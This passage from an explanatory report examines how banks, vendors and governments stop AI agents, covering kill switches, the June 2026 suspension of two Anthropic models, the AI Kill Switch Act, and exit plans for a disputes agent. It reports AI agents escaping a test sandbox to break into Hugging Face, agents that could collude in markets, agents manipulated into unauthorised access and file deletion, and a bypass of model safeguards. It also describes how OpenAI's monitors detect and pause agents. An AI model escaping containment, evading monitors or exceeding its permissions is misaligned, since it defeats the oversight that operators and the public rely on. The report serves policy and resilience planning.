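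A switch at each firm may also miss problems that arise between firms. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Each agent might do this while staying within its own firm's limits. The Bank was already exploring trading kill switches for AI in July, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026).

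Other regulators are still working out their approach. The US futures regulator scheduled a panel for 28 October on whether and how its rules should apply to autonomous agents (EconoTimes, *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading*, 2026). Hong Kong's securities regulator is preparing guidance that keeps humans accountable (Srinivasan, *SFC to issue new guidance for agentic AI on rising tech adoption*, 2026). They may have some time, since traders think agentic trading is still a long way off, partly because of the risk of rogue agents (St. Clair, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts*, 2026).

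### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

A trading firm can cancel a purchased algorithm's open orders even if it barely understands the algorithm and cannot reach the supplier, because the orders pass through a few controlled points on their way to the market. The disputes bank can cancel its queued refunds in the same way. Each refund also has an amount, so the bank can automatically block large or repeated refunds, much as a broker blocks oversized or duplicate orders.

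The comparison is weaker for the agent's other actions than for its claims, which the card network has a procedure for withdrawing. If the agent also emails customers, closes cases and corrects addresses in the bank's records, each action needs a different remedy, and no single message cancels them all. The bank cannot unsend an email that a customer has read. It can reopen the cases if a log shows which ones the agent closed, and it can restore an address if it kept the old one.

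EU exchanges require members to test, before they connect, that they can cancel orders. The tests also cover "cancel on disconnect", a command that removes a member's open orders if its connection drops. When an AI agent loses access to its model, no comparable mechanism cancels its pending actions by default.

Limits are also harder to set for an agent than for a trading algorithm. Software can easily detect an order a hundred times the usual size, but there is no similar number for an email that gives a customer bad advice. Knight's staff could see an enormous position building up as soon as the market opened, even though they didn't know why, but a bank might learn about the bad advice weeks later, from a complaint.

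The disputes agent does have the advantage of working slowly. It handles eight complaints at a time, while Knight averaged almost 1,500 trades a second, so a person at the bank has a realistic chance of stepping in before much money is lost.

Stopping the bank's agent may harm its customers more than halting a broker's trading system harms the broker's customers. Many of the broker's customers can send their next orders through another broker, but a customer with a disputed card payment can't take it to another bank. She has to wait until her own bank restarts the agent or finds someone to do its work.

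## How a vendor or a government switches off a model

A bank decides when to revoke its agent's credential, but it has no say in whether the model behind the agent stays available. The model vendor can suspend the account billed for the model or retire the version the agent uses. A government can order the vendor to cut off access. A technical fault can also take the model offline without anyone intending it. Of these, only retirement normally comes with weeks or months of warning.

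### Suspension, outages and retirement

A vendor may suspend an account because it believes the customer has broken the terms of service, for example by using the model to attack other people's computers. The contract determines how much warning the customer gets, and a vendor that thinks an attack is under way has good reason to give none. In the disputes example, the agent supplier holds the account, so any warning goes to the supplier. The bank could lose its agent because of what another of the supplier's customers did. The bank should ask the supplier which suspension terms it has accepted and whether it will pass warnings on.

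An outage comes without notice, and at the start nobody knows how long it will last. Agent software can often distinguish an outage from a retirement by the error it receives. Anthropic's API, for example, returns a "not found" error when software requests a retired model. Retrying often works during an outage but never after a retirement, so software that treats every error as temporary could spend hours calling a retired model.

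Vendors routinely retire models to free computing capacity for newer ones. The two policies below, from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's *Deprecations*, differ considerably in how much time customers have to switch to another model.

| Vendor and type of model | Minimum notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, publicly released models | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: announced 23 November 2026, ends 22 January 2027 |
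| OpenAI, generally available models | 6 months | GPT-5: announced 11 June 2026, ends 11 December 2026 |
| OpenAI, specialised variants | 3 months | A chat version of GPT-5.2: announced 8 May 2026, ended 10 August 2026 |
| OpenAI, preview models | Possibly as little as 2 weeks | A model for operating computers: announced 22 April 2026, ended 23 July 2026 |

A model version doesn't last long by a bank's standards. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose full name includes a date in September 2025, stopped working on Anthropic's API 14 months later, on 30 November 2026. Anthropic lists tentative earliest retirement dates for its current models, such as 9 November 2027 for Claude Fable 5.2, so a bank can roughly plan its next replacement when it adopts a model. Vendors also retire the tools around a model. In June 2026, OpenAI gave customers about six months to leave Agent Builder, a product for assembling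 agents.

Retirement dates can also depend on who runs the model. Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, sets its own retirement schedule for Claude, and so does Google for the version it manages. The same model may therefore be retired on one service while still running on another. Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through its own API, but it tells cloud customers to check for themselves which dates apply. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud host, warns that it may adjust its notice periods to fit the vendor's.

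When a vendor retires a model, the firm at the end of the chain may have to update its own systems. Make, which sells software for automating business tasks, told its customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow using either of two older Claude models would fail after that date. Customers had to find the affected steps and choose a new model for each one.

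If safety or compliance concerns require OpenAI to retire a model faster than its usual notice periods allow, the company promises only as much notice as is reasonably possible. A bank can plan around an ordinary retirement, but it has to be ready for a faster one at any time.

### The June 2026 suspension

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, which is part of the model's supply chain as one of Anthropic's hosts, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the government's action to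 Amazon's report of these findings.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US Commerce Department. Export controls usually restrict what companies send abroad, but they can also restrict what foreign nationals may use inside the country. This directive, which took effect immediately, barred all foreign nationals from using both models, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

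In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown in Fortune at 12:25 a.m., about seven hours after the directive arrived. Customers had a few hours' warning at most, and only if they were following Anthropic's announcements. The directive arrived at 10:21 p.m. London time on a Friday. Better identity checks might have kept some American customers online, but they would not have helped a British bank, because most of its staff are foreign nationals under American law.

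The government gave only a brief explanation. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that officials feared hostile users could get past the safeguards. It also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 from the market voluntarily. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

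Anthropic complied but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It also argued that if everyone had to recall models over such narrow bypasses, nearly all new releases would stop. Anthropic later reported that at least eight other models, some much weaker, could produce the same exploit code.

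If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep anyone from getting that exploit. But nearly all the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in getting two products back on sale. Officials may also have been more worried about what a similar trick could extract later than about this exploit, since Anthropic described the underlying model as better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws.

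Outsiders disagreed about the motive. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, called the order "cartoonish" and could not tell whether officials were targeting Anthropic or were just extremely hawkish. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its own product as a weapon.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July for customers who used Anthropic's own services. Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds got it soon afterwards, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A British bank whose supplier used Fable 5 through one of these clouds would therefore have been among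 the last to regain access.

The restored model was also slightly different. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in the Amazon report. It blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and these went to Opus 4.8 instead. Some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse. A firm that had tested an agent on the model before 12 June had good reason to retest the agent.

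There is little evidence of harm to particular firms. Neither Anthropic's announcements nor Fortune's reports identify a company that had to halt a service. The models had been on sale for three days, too short for most firms to build much on them, and customers could fall back on older Claude models. The disruption could be far worse if a government withdrew a model that firms had relied on for a year.

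Lawyers saw a risk for firms whose software switches automatically to the newest model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for settings that still pointed to the suspended models and to check that no intermediary was still sending requests to them. The law firm also warned that moving to another model might need its own review because of promises to customers or rules on handling data. The firm described the directive as the first known US use of export controls on a specific frontier model.

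### Models that a vendor cannot recall

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening because the model ran on computers that Anthropic or its hosts controlled. Two months earlier, the company had told a US appeals court that it could not switch off a model that the Pentagon was using.

That case began as a dispute over Anthropic's contract terms, which barred customers from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department to require "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts, and on 26 February Anthropic rejected them. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March. Three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

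The Pentagon argued that Anthropic could sabotage or subvert its computer systems. Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* reports that Anthropic replied in its April filing that it could not see its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, and had no kill switch or other technical means of controlling them. Anthropic added that the Pentagon could test the models before using them. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector work, had given similar evidence under oath in a parallel case in California. *When the Court Said Orwellian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports his testimony that Claude ran on an air-gapped system (one cut off from outside networks) and that Anthropic could not update it without the Pentagon's knowledge and action.

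At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, put more weight on trust. She warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). This argument is better than the one about sabotage, because a vendor with no remote access can still refuse to supply the next version. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that a government that did not trust the company could stop buying from it without calling it a national security threat.

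Two courts have since ruled in opposite ways on two separate designations made under different laws. Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one on 27 August, noting that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which did not fit a genuine fear of sabotage (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). The D.C. Circuit upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk, so Anthropic's lack of a switch was not enough to win the case.

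On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree because it had reversed pro-executive panels in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

Published weights are even harder to recall. Once a developer posts a model's weights (its learned parameters) for download, users never have to contact the developer again. The developer can take down its own copy or change the licence for future downloads, but the copies on other people's machines keep working. Anthropic knows that the Pentagon has Claude, whereas the developer of an open-weight model may not know who has a copy. People can also modify the weights and publish them again under another name.

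The developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model that a bank runs on its own machines, which makes open weights attractive as a backup. The bank can still stop its own agent, since the credentials and queues work the same way with any model. But if researchers find a dangerous fault in the model, the developer can only publish a corrected version and hope that people install it. A cloud host, however, can shut down the copy it runs for customers at any time.

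In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed building the switch into AI chips, which would run only with a valid authorisation, according to Axios's overview of AI kill switches. Versions of the technology exist, but engineers would have to harden them against people determined to bypass them. Countries would also have to agree to build the mechanism into all advanced AI chips. Even then, older chips without it could still run models that people had already downloaded.

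### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would let the US government shut down AI systems without relying on export controls. The details here come from the draft that Lieu's office posted (US House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026), which is dated ten days before the bill was introduced on 23 July.

The bill covers a company that operates a covered AI system or a product that incorporates one, offers that technology to others through an API or hosted service, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. Large model vendors would clearly qualify, and a big model host or agent supplier might. A bank that only uses an agent in its own business would not. The bill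 also exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference, which means stopping the model from producing output
- end users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down

They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them.

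The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these actions after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary of Homeland Security would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred outside testing. One kind of covered incident is unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The other kinds require no minimum harm: interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding something from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

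The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, and notify affected operators and users as far as it could. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the shutdown would continue while the request was pending. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also seek review in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. Defying an order could bring a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

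By 19 October the bill had 12 cosponsors, two of them Republicans, but it was still in committee and had not received a vote, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*.

Supporters of the bill say no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down when something goes wrong. They also argue developers with good controls will be able to sell into higher-stakes markets (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*). The bill would offer more protection than Anthropic had in June, because it defines what can trigger an order and requires a report to Congress. Anthropic has said it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. But the bill would leave export controls in place, so a future administration could still use those instead.

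The most serious objection is that the power could be abused. The Secretary would decide whether an incident had happened, issue the order and hear the first appeal, and a company could lose weeks of business before a court ruled. The Anthropic dispute makes this risk more than theoretical, since Judge Lin found that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights and warned against using national security to retaliate against critics.

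The bill may also be too broad. Its examples of losing control include an AI system acting against its operator's instructions in a "high-stakes context". Read literally, that might cover a disputes agent that fraudsters had tricked into paying them, even if the loss was only £4,100. Orders must be proportionate, which should prevent anyone from shutting down a whole model over such an incident, but the Secretary decides what is proportionate.

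In other ways, the bill is too narrow. Lieu and Moran cited the June suspension when they introduced it, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. But the bypass that Amazon's researchers reported would probably not have counted as a covered incident, because nobody had died and the model had not escaped anyone's control. The bill directs the Secretary to consider how companies release model weights when updating the definitions each year, but changing the definitions would not switch off copies that people have already downloaded.

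Businesses that depend on a model also worry about what happens to their work after a shutdown, as TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes. The bill would have the Secretary consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether to require companies to be able to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model. It does not guarantee either, so a bank would have to arrange its own switch-over.

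### How OpenAI pauses its own agents

OpenAI rewrote its internal stopping procedure after its agents escaped an isolated cybersecurity test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the new procedure.

OpenAI uses small detectors to inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each word or piece of a word. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of first detecting the activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. These teams then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.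 An agent could therefore run for about an hour between the first detection and the pause.

In August, this monitoring covered training and tests in which OpenAI's more capable models used tools. It also covered all tool use by Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs eight days later, on 19 July. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp what this meant. OpenAI believes that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That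 estimate comes from running the monitors on past activity after improving them with knowledge of what had happened, so they may do less well against something unfamiliar.

OpenAI has also written clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and it eventually wants the most serious alerts to trigger a shutdown automatically. It can pause an internal test first and investigate afterwards because the pause delays research but doesn't interrupt a customer's business. If a vendor applied the same rule to a model it sells to the public, one false alarm could stop thousands of firms' agents at once.

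## Exit plans for leaving a technology provider

If a bank suddenly loses the AI agent that handles its disputes, customers are still waiting for their money, whether the bank stopped the agent itself or someone else withdrew the model. Bank regulators worried about depending on outside providers long before AI agents existed, mainly because of cloud computing and outsourced administration. They expect a bank to plan how it would leave a provider before it has any reason to leave.

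### What regulators require

The main EU law on exit plans is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. In Britain, banks and insurers had to meet the Prudential Regulation Authority's (PRA) supervisory statement on outsourcing, *SS2/21*, by March 2022. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued their Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships in June 2023.

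| Text | Legal force | Who it covers | What needs an exit plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Binding law | Most EU financial firms | Technology services that support a "critical or important" function |
| SS2/21 | The regulator's expectations of how firms should comply with its rules | UK banks, building societies, insurers and some investment firms, plus UK branches of overseas banks and insurers | Every material outsourcing arrangement |
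| US guidance | Guidance without the force of law | Banks that the three agencies supervise | No fixed category, but "critical activities" need the closest attention |

Article 28 of DORA requires a firm to be able to leave a technology provider that supports a critical or important function without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or giving clients a worse service. A function is critical or important if losing it would seriously harm the firm's finances, its services or its ability to meet the conditions of its licence. The firm must document its exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. It must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another provider or back in-house.

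Article 28 also lists four situations in which the firm must be able to end the contract:

- the provider seriously breaches the law or the contract
- the firm's monitoring reveals something that could change how the service performs
- the provider has demonstrable weaknesses in managing technology risk
- the arrangement prevents the regulator from supervising the firm properly

The second might cover an agent supplier that changes the model beneath its product.

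Article 30 of DORA requires every technology contract to set minimum notice periods and ensure the firm can get its data back in an accessible format, even if the provider becomes insolvent. Contracts for critical or important functions must also include a "mandatory adequate transition period" during which the provider keeps the service running while the firm moves. DORA doesn't specify how long this period should be.

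SS2/21 distinguishes a planned exit, perhaps for a better price, from a stressed exit, in which the provider has failed or cut off service. The PRA concentrates on stressed exits and treats them as a last resort, for disruption that ordinary backup arrangements cannot handle. It has no preferred method, so a firm can bring the work in-house, move it to another provider or do something else, as long as its important services continue within its impact tolerance, the maximum disruption it has decided it can accept.

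SS2/21 is less clear about AI models. The PRA lists "off-the-shelf" machine learning models among the purchases that may not count as outsourcing. The disputes bank's contract with its agent supplier probably does count, because the agent continuously does work that the bank's staff would otherwise do, but a model that the bank bought directly might not. Whether an arrangement counts as outsourcing matters less than it seems to, because the PRA expects equally robust controls over any arrangement that is equally important or risky.

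Under the American guidance, a bank should consider whether it would move an activity to another company, bring it in-house or drop it, and how much time and money that would take. The guidance suggests contract terms that allow an orderly transition, whereas DORA requires them.

### A plan for the disputes agent

Suppose the agent clears all 4,000 disputes that arrive each day. The bank's remaining investigators can clear 600 a day, and the bank has decided it can tolerate a backlog of 8,000. It writes its exit plan before signing the contract, as the PRA recommends, because it is already comparing suppliers and can still negotiate the terms it will need.

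The bank starts a planned exit if the agent's error rate exceeds 2% in two monthly samples in a row, or if the supplier is due to retire the model and has no tested replacement. It starts a stressed exit if the supplier becomes insolvent, a government orders the model's withdrawal, or an outage lasts four hours and nobody can say when it will end. The limit is four hours because waiting a full day to see whether the service returns would add 3,400 cases to the bank's backlog.

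The head of payment operations can declare an exit, and a deputy covers weekends. The PRA expects firms to decide in advance who can activate the plan. A different person can stop the agent, and should not wait for the exit decision before doing so.

As a fallback, investigators borrowed from other departments first work through the queue by hand. The long-term replacement, which the bank has already vetted but does not normally use, is a second supplier's agent built on a different vendor's model. The PRA also wants firms to consider temporary measures that would be unsuitable long-term. For example, the bank could refund very small claims without investigating them.

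**Data and records.** The bank needs the open cases and their evidence, the claims it has filed with the card network, and the reasons for past decisions, which customers may challenge. It also needs a copy of the settings it chose for the agent. The contract may entitle the bank to all of this, but an insolvent supplier may have nobody left to send it. The bank therefore copies the records to its own systems every night and regularly checks that the copies match the supplier's records.

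Before the replacement goes live, the bank tests it on 2,000 old disputes whose correct outcomes it knows, including some that contain the fraudsters' wording. The plan sets a pass mark and names the person who can accept a lower score in an emergency. A different model may need much more work than this.

**Timetable.** The bank allows ten days for a stressed exit:

| Day | Work |
|---|---|
| 0 | Declare the exit, revoke the old agent's credentials and move borrowed staff to the queue |
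| 1 | Load the latest copy of the records and check open claims with the card network |
| 2–4 | Connect the replacement to the bank's systems with new credentials |
| 5–7 | Test it on old disputes and fix what fails |
| 8–9 | Let it draft decisions while people approve each one |
| 10 | Give it the whole queue |

The bank rehearses its exit plan once a year by moving 400 live cases from the agent to the reserve staff for a day. This costs more than a tabletop discussion, but a discussion would not reveal that half of the reserve staff no longer have working logins. The PRA warns that a test can create its own risks, such as data theft, so the bank gives the staff only the access they need and removes it that evening.

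### The staff needed for a ten-day switch-over

With 4,000 cases arriving and 600 cleared each day, the backlog grows by 3,400 a day and passes the limit of 8,000 after about 2.4 days, but the exit takes ten days. In that time 40,000 cases arrive, and at most 8,000 can still be waiting at the end, so people have to clear at least 32,000, or an average of 3,200 a day.

The general formula is:

minimum manual capacity per day = daily arrivals − (tolerated backlog ÷ days of switch-over)

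If one investigator clears 30 cases a day, the bank needs 107 investigators and has 20. The number it needs depends heavily on how fast it can switch.

| Length of switch-over | Cases people must clear each day | Investigators needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0 | 0 |
| 3 days | About 1,330 | 45 |
| 5 days | 2,400 | 80 |
| 10 days | 3,200 | 107 |
| 30 days | About 3,730 | 125 |

Shortening the switch-over saves few staff until it takes only a few days. Cutting it from 30 days to ten saves 18 investigators, while cutting it from five days to three saves 35. In practice, this bank must either switch within two or three days or be able to do most of the agent's job by hand.

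Even 3,200 a day is optimistic, because it assumes that the extra staff start immediately. If they arrive after two days, and the original 20 together clear 600 a day until then, the enlarged team has to clear 3,850 a day for the remaining eight days. The 8,000 cases left on day ten would take the original investigators about another 13 days, because a replacement that clears 4,000 a day can only keep up with new arrivals.

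If the bank automatically refunded disputes under £25, and these made up 40% of the total, it would have only 2,400 a day to investigate and would need 54 people instead of 107. At an average of £12 each, the refunds would cost about £192,000 over ten days, though the agent would have approved many of them anyway. The bank should keep the rule secret because fraudsters could exploit it.

### Whether an exit plan makes a stop usable

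These numbers illustrate Duffus and May's argument that managers will not disable a system they cannot replace. Suppose the manager learns that fraudsters are taking about £4,100 a night through the agent. Without a fallback, stopping it would breach the bank's tolerance in 2.4 days and leave thousands of customers waiting. The manager might reasonably leave the agent running and look for a fix, as Knight Capital's staff did with their trading system. With reserve staff and a tested replacement, the manager can stop the agent and keep the backlog within the limit, though this would take a lot of overtime.

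But the argument applies less to short stops. This bank could turn its agent off for two days, have nobody work on disputes, and only just reach its limit, so a manager who hesitates to stop it for an hour must have some other reason. A fallback matters when nobody knows how long the stop will last, as is often the case at first.

Unclear authority can also delay a stop, as Perez's incident data suggest, and a replacement agent doesn't solve that problem.

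An exit plan could even delay stopping the agent. If staff believe that stopping it means activating the whole plan, with senior approval and 87 borrowed colleagues, they may wait until they are certain it is necessary. The bank should let a duty manager stop the agent at once and give the head of operations a few hours to decide whether to leave the supplier.

Duffus and May support their argument with reasoning rather than data. Evidence that banks with rehearsed fallbacks stop faulty systems sooner would make it more convincing. Still, a bank that cannot do the work any other way will eventually have to turn the agent back on, whether or not anyone has fixed it.

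### Where exit plans fail

A contract may give the bank a right to leave that it can't use. FinTech Global's *DORA compliance* cites Copla, a compliance vendor, as saying that many financial firms think termination rights and a notice period are enough for an exit plan. Copla points out that a firm can be legally free to end a service but have no practical way to move it. Copla has an interest in selling help with this, but the 107 investigators are an example of the problem.

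The contract may also bind only the agent supplier, not the vendor whose model it uses. DORA's transition period would oblige the supplier to keep serving an EU bank, but the supplier cannot do so if the vendor has withdrawn the model. DORA requires firms to weigh the risks of subcontracting and long supply chains, but that doesn't give the bank a contract with the vendor. The bank can ask its supplier to obtain matching terms from the vendor, though a small supplier may have little influence over a large vendor. According to PwC, under SS2/21 a firm should alert the PRA if a provider will not include the required terms in a material outsourcing agreement. The firm still has to decide whether to sign the agreement without them.

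Regulators give firms considerable discretion over how thoroughly to test their exit plans. DORA requires "sufficient" testing, and the PRA wants firms to test stressed exits "as far as possible". In 2019 the PRA reviewed insurers' plans for losing the companies that administered their policies. It found good practices such as named contacts, tested assumptions and plans to work with other insurers that used the same company. The PRA did not publish how many insurers followed these practices, so the review doesn't show how often plans would fail.

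The same review praised insurers that understood how hard it is to use step-in rights when the provider runs shared systems. These rights let a customer take over a failing provider's service. The disputes bank would have the same difficulty, because its agent supplier serves many banks from the same servers and one bank could not easily take over only its own part. If the supplier collapsed, all of those banks would also be looking for investigators and a replacement agent in the same week, so an exit plan that would work for one bank alone might not work.

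The European Central Bank, which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, has asked them to consider losing a cloud provider abruptly. A 2024 draft of its guide on cloud outsourcing described a worst case in which cloud services are unavailable and a bank has to leave without the provider's cooperation. This scenario tests an exit plan for disputes better than an orderly handover does, because the bank can't rely on the provider's help with records and settings.

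Staff may also be slower than the plan assumes. An investigator who has spent two years handling only the agent's hardest cases may be out of practice at routine ones, and borrowed staff may never have handled either kind. If the 107 investigators each clear 20 cases a day instead of 30, the backlog passes 8,000 on the fifth day. The annual rehearsal gives the bank a realistic daily clearance rate to plan with and gives the reserve staff some practice.

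A government order can override any transition period in a contract. When the US government made Anthropic suspend two models in June 2026, a customer's contract could not have obliged the company to keep supplying them. The PRA suggests escrow as one temporary measure, in which an independent party holds, for example, a copy of the software for the customer. Escrow could help if a supplier went bankrupt, but using the copy might be illegal if a government had banned the model. The bank therefore needs a fallback that the order would not cover, such as having its own staff do the work.

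### The Financial Stability Board's practices for AI

Regulators wrote these outsourcing rules before banks began using AI agents. On 15 October 2026, the FSB published 12 voluntary practices for financial firms that use AI. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the last practice covers outside AI providers, including supply chain concentration and business continuity. The final report also describes a life insurer whose tests showed that people could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files, and a firm could need to stop an agent like that without notice.

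The FSB's June consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes exit strategies for important and risky uses, which may include another AI provider or the ability to continue the service manually. The draft suggests that firms ask providers how they have tested their ability to cope with severe shortages of hardware or energy, and explore joint exercises with them. If a provider will not share enough information, the firm can test more before deployment, start with low-risk uses or supervise the system more closely. If that isn't enough, it may decide not to use the product.

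These are sensible suggestions, but a supervisor could not use them to judge whether 20 investigators are enough. Orrick (2026), a law firm, notes that the FSB also said it had not designed the practices to address the risks of frontier models, the most capable AI models, though some would help. The draft appeared on 10 June, two days before the US government's order to Anthropic. According to DIGIT, revisions after the consultation expanded the coverage of agentic AI and third-party risks, but the practices remained non-binding.

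Skadden, another law firm, expects the practices to affect how supervisors work even though they are voluntary (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). This helps explain why the industry cared about the wording. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) broadly agreed with the FSB's account of the benefits and risks but did not want the practices or case studies to become prescriptive. It also welcomed the FSB's recognition that avoiding AI can create risks. JPMorganChase, as described earlier, wanted minimum controls and disclosure for outside suppliers of agents. The two positions are compatible, and both suit banks, which would keep their flexibility while their suppliers took on firmer duties.

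The International Capital Market Association (ICMA, 2026) suggested a separate practice on workforce planning. Its suggestion was more about AI training than preserving manual skills, but a workforce plan could cover both. The final list does not include this practice, although the report names the loss of staff skills as a risk of AI.

### What the EU Data Act adds

The EU Data Act gives business customers, including banks, a right to switch between "data processing services", a category that includes cloud computing. Its switching rules have applied since September 2025. A provider can require at most two months' notice and must then normally complete the move within 30 days, keeping the service running in the meantime. If 30 days is technically unfeasible, the provider can take up to seven months. The customer then has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. From 12 January 2027,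 providers may not charge for switching.

These periods suit a planned exit but are little help to a bank that has 2.4 days. They apply when the customer decides to leave, so they don't stop a vendor from retiring a model or a government from ordering its withdrawal.

The Act defines a data processing service as on-demand network access to a shared, scalable pool of computing resources, and does not specifically mention access to AI models. An agent supplier's online software probably fits this definition. A model sold through an API arguably does too, since the customer uses the vendor's or host's computers on demand. A model that a bank downloads and runs on its own machines would not.

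Even if the Act covers a model API, the customer could take its input and output data, which for the disputes bank might include case records and the agent's past answers, but not the model. The Act excludes material protected by the provider's intellectual property rights or trade secrets. Only providers of basic computing infrastructure have to help customers achieve comparable results on the new service. The bank could therefore transfer all of its records to a new vendor and find that the new vendor's model decides disputes differently.

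## Whether one AI model can be substituted for another

*Substitutability* is how easily, how quickly and at what cost a firm can replace a provider's service. A second model is a substitute only if it does the work about as well as the first and is still available when the first is not. The disputes bank could copy its case files to a new vendor in a day, but the new vendor's model might refuse a refund that the old one would have approved.

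### How regulators assess substitutability

Before a firm signs a contract for a technology service that supports a critical or important function, Article 29 of DORA requires it to consider whether the provider would be hard to replace, and whether the firm would end up with several such contracts with the same provider or closely connected ones. The firm must then weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as using a different provider. If the contract allows subcontracting, the firm must also consider whether a long or complex chain would make the service hard to monitor.

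EU firms keep a register of their technology contracts, which supervisors can collect and compare. The European Commission's template for the register includes these fields for services that support critical or important functions:

| Field | Permitted answers | A plausible answer for the disputes agent |
|---|---|---|
| How easily the firm could replace the provider | Easily, with medium complexity, with high complexity, or not at all | High complexity |
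| Why it would be difficult | No real alternatives, difficulty of migrating, or both | Difficulty of migrating |
| Whether an exit plan exists | Yes or no | Yes |
| Whether the firm could bring the service in-house | Easily, with difficulty, or with high complexity | With difficulty |
| Effect of losing the service | Low, medium, high or not assessed | High |
| Whether the firm has identified another provider | Yes, no or not assessed | Yes |

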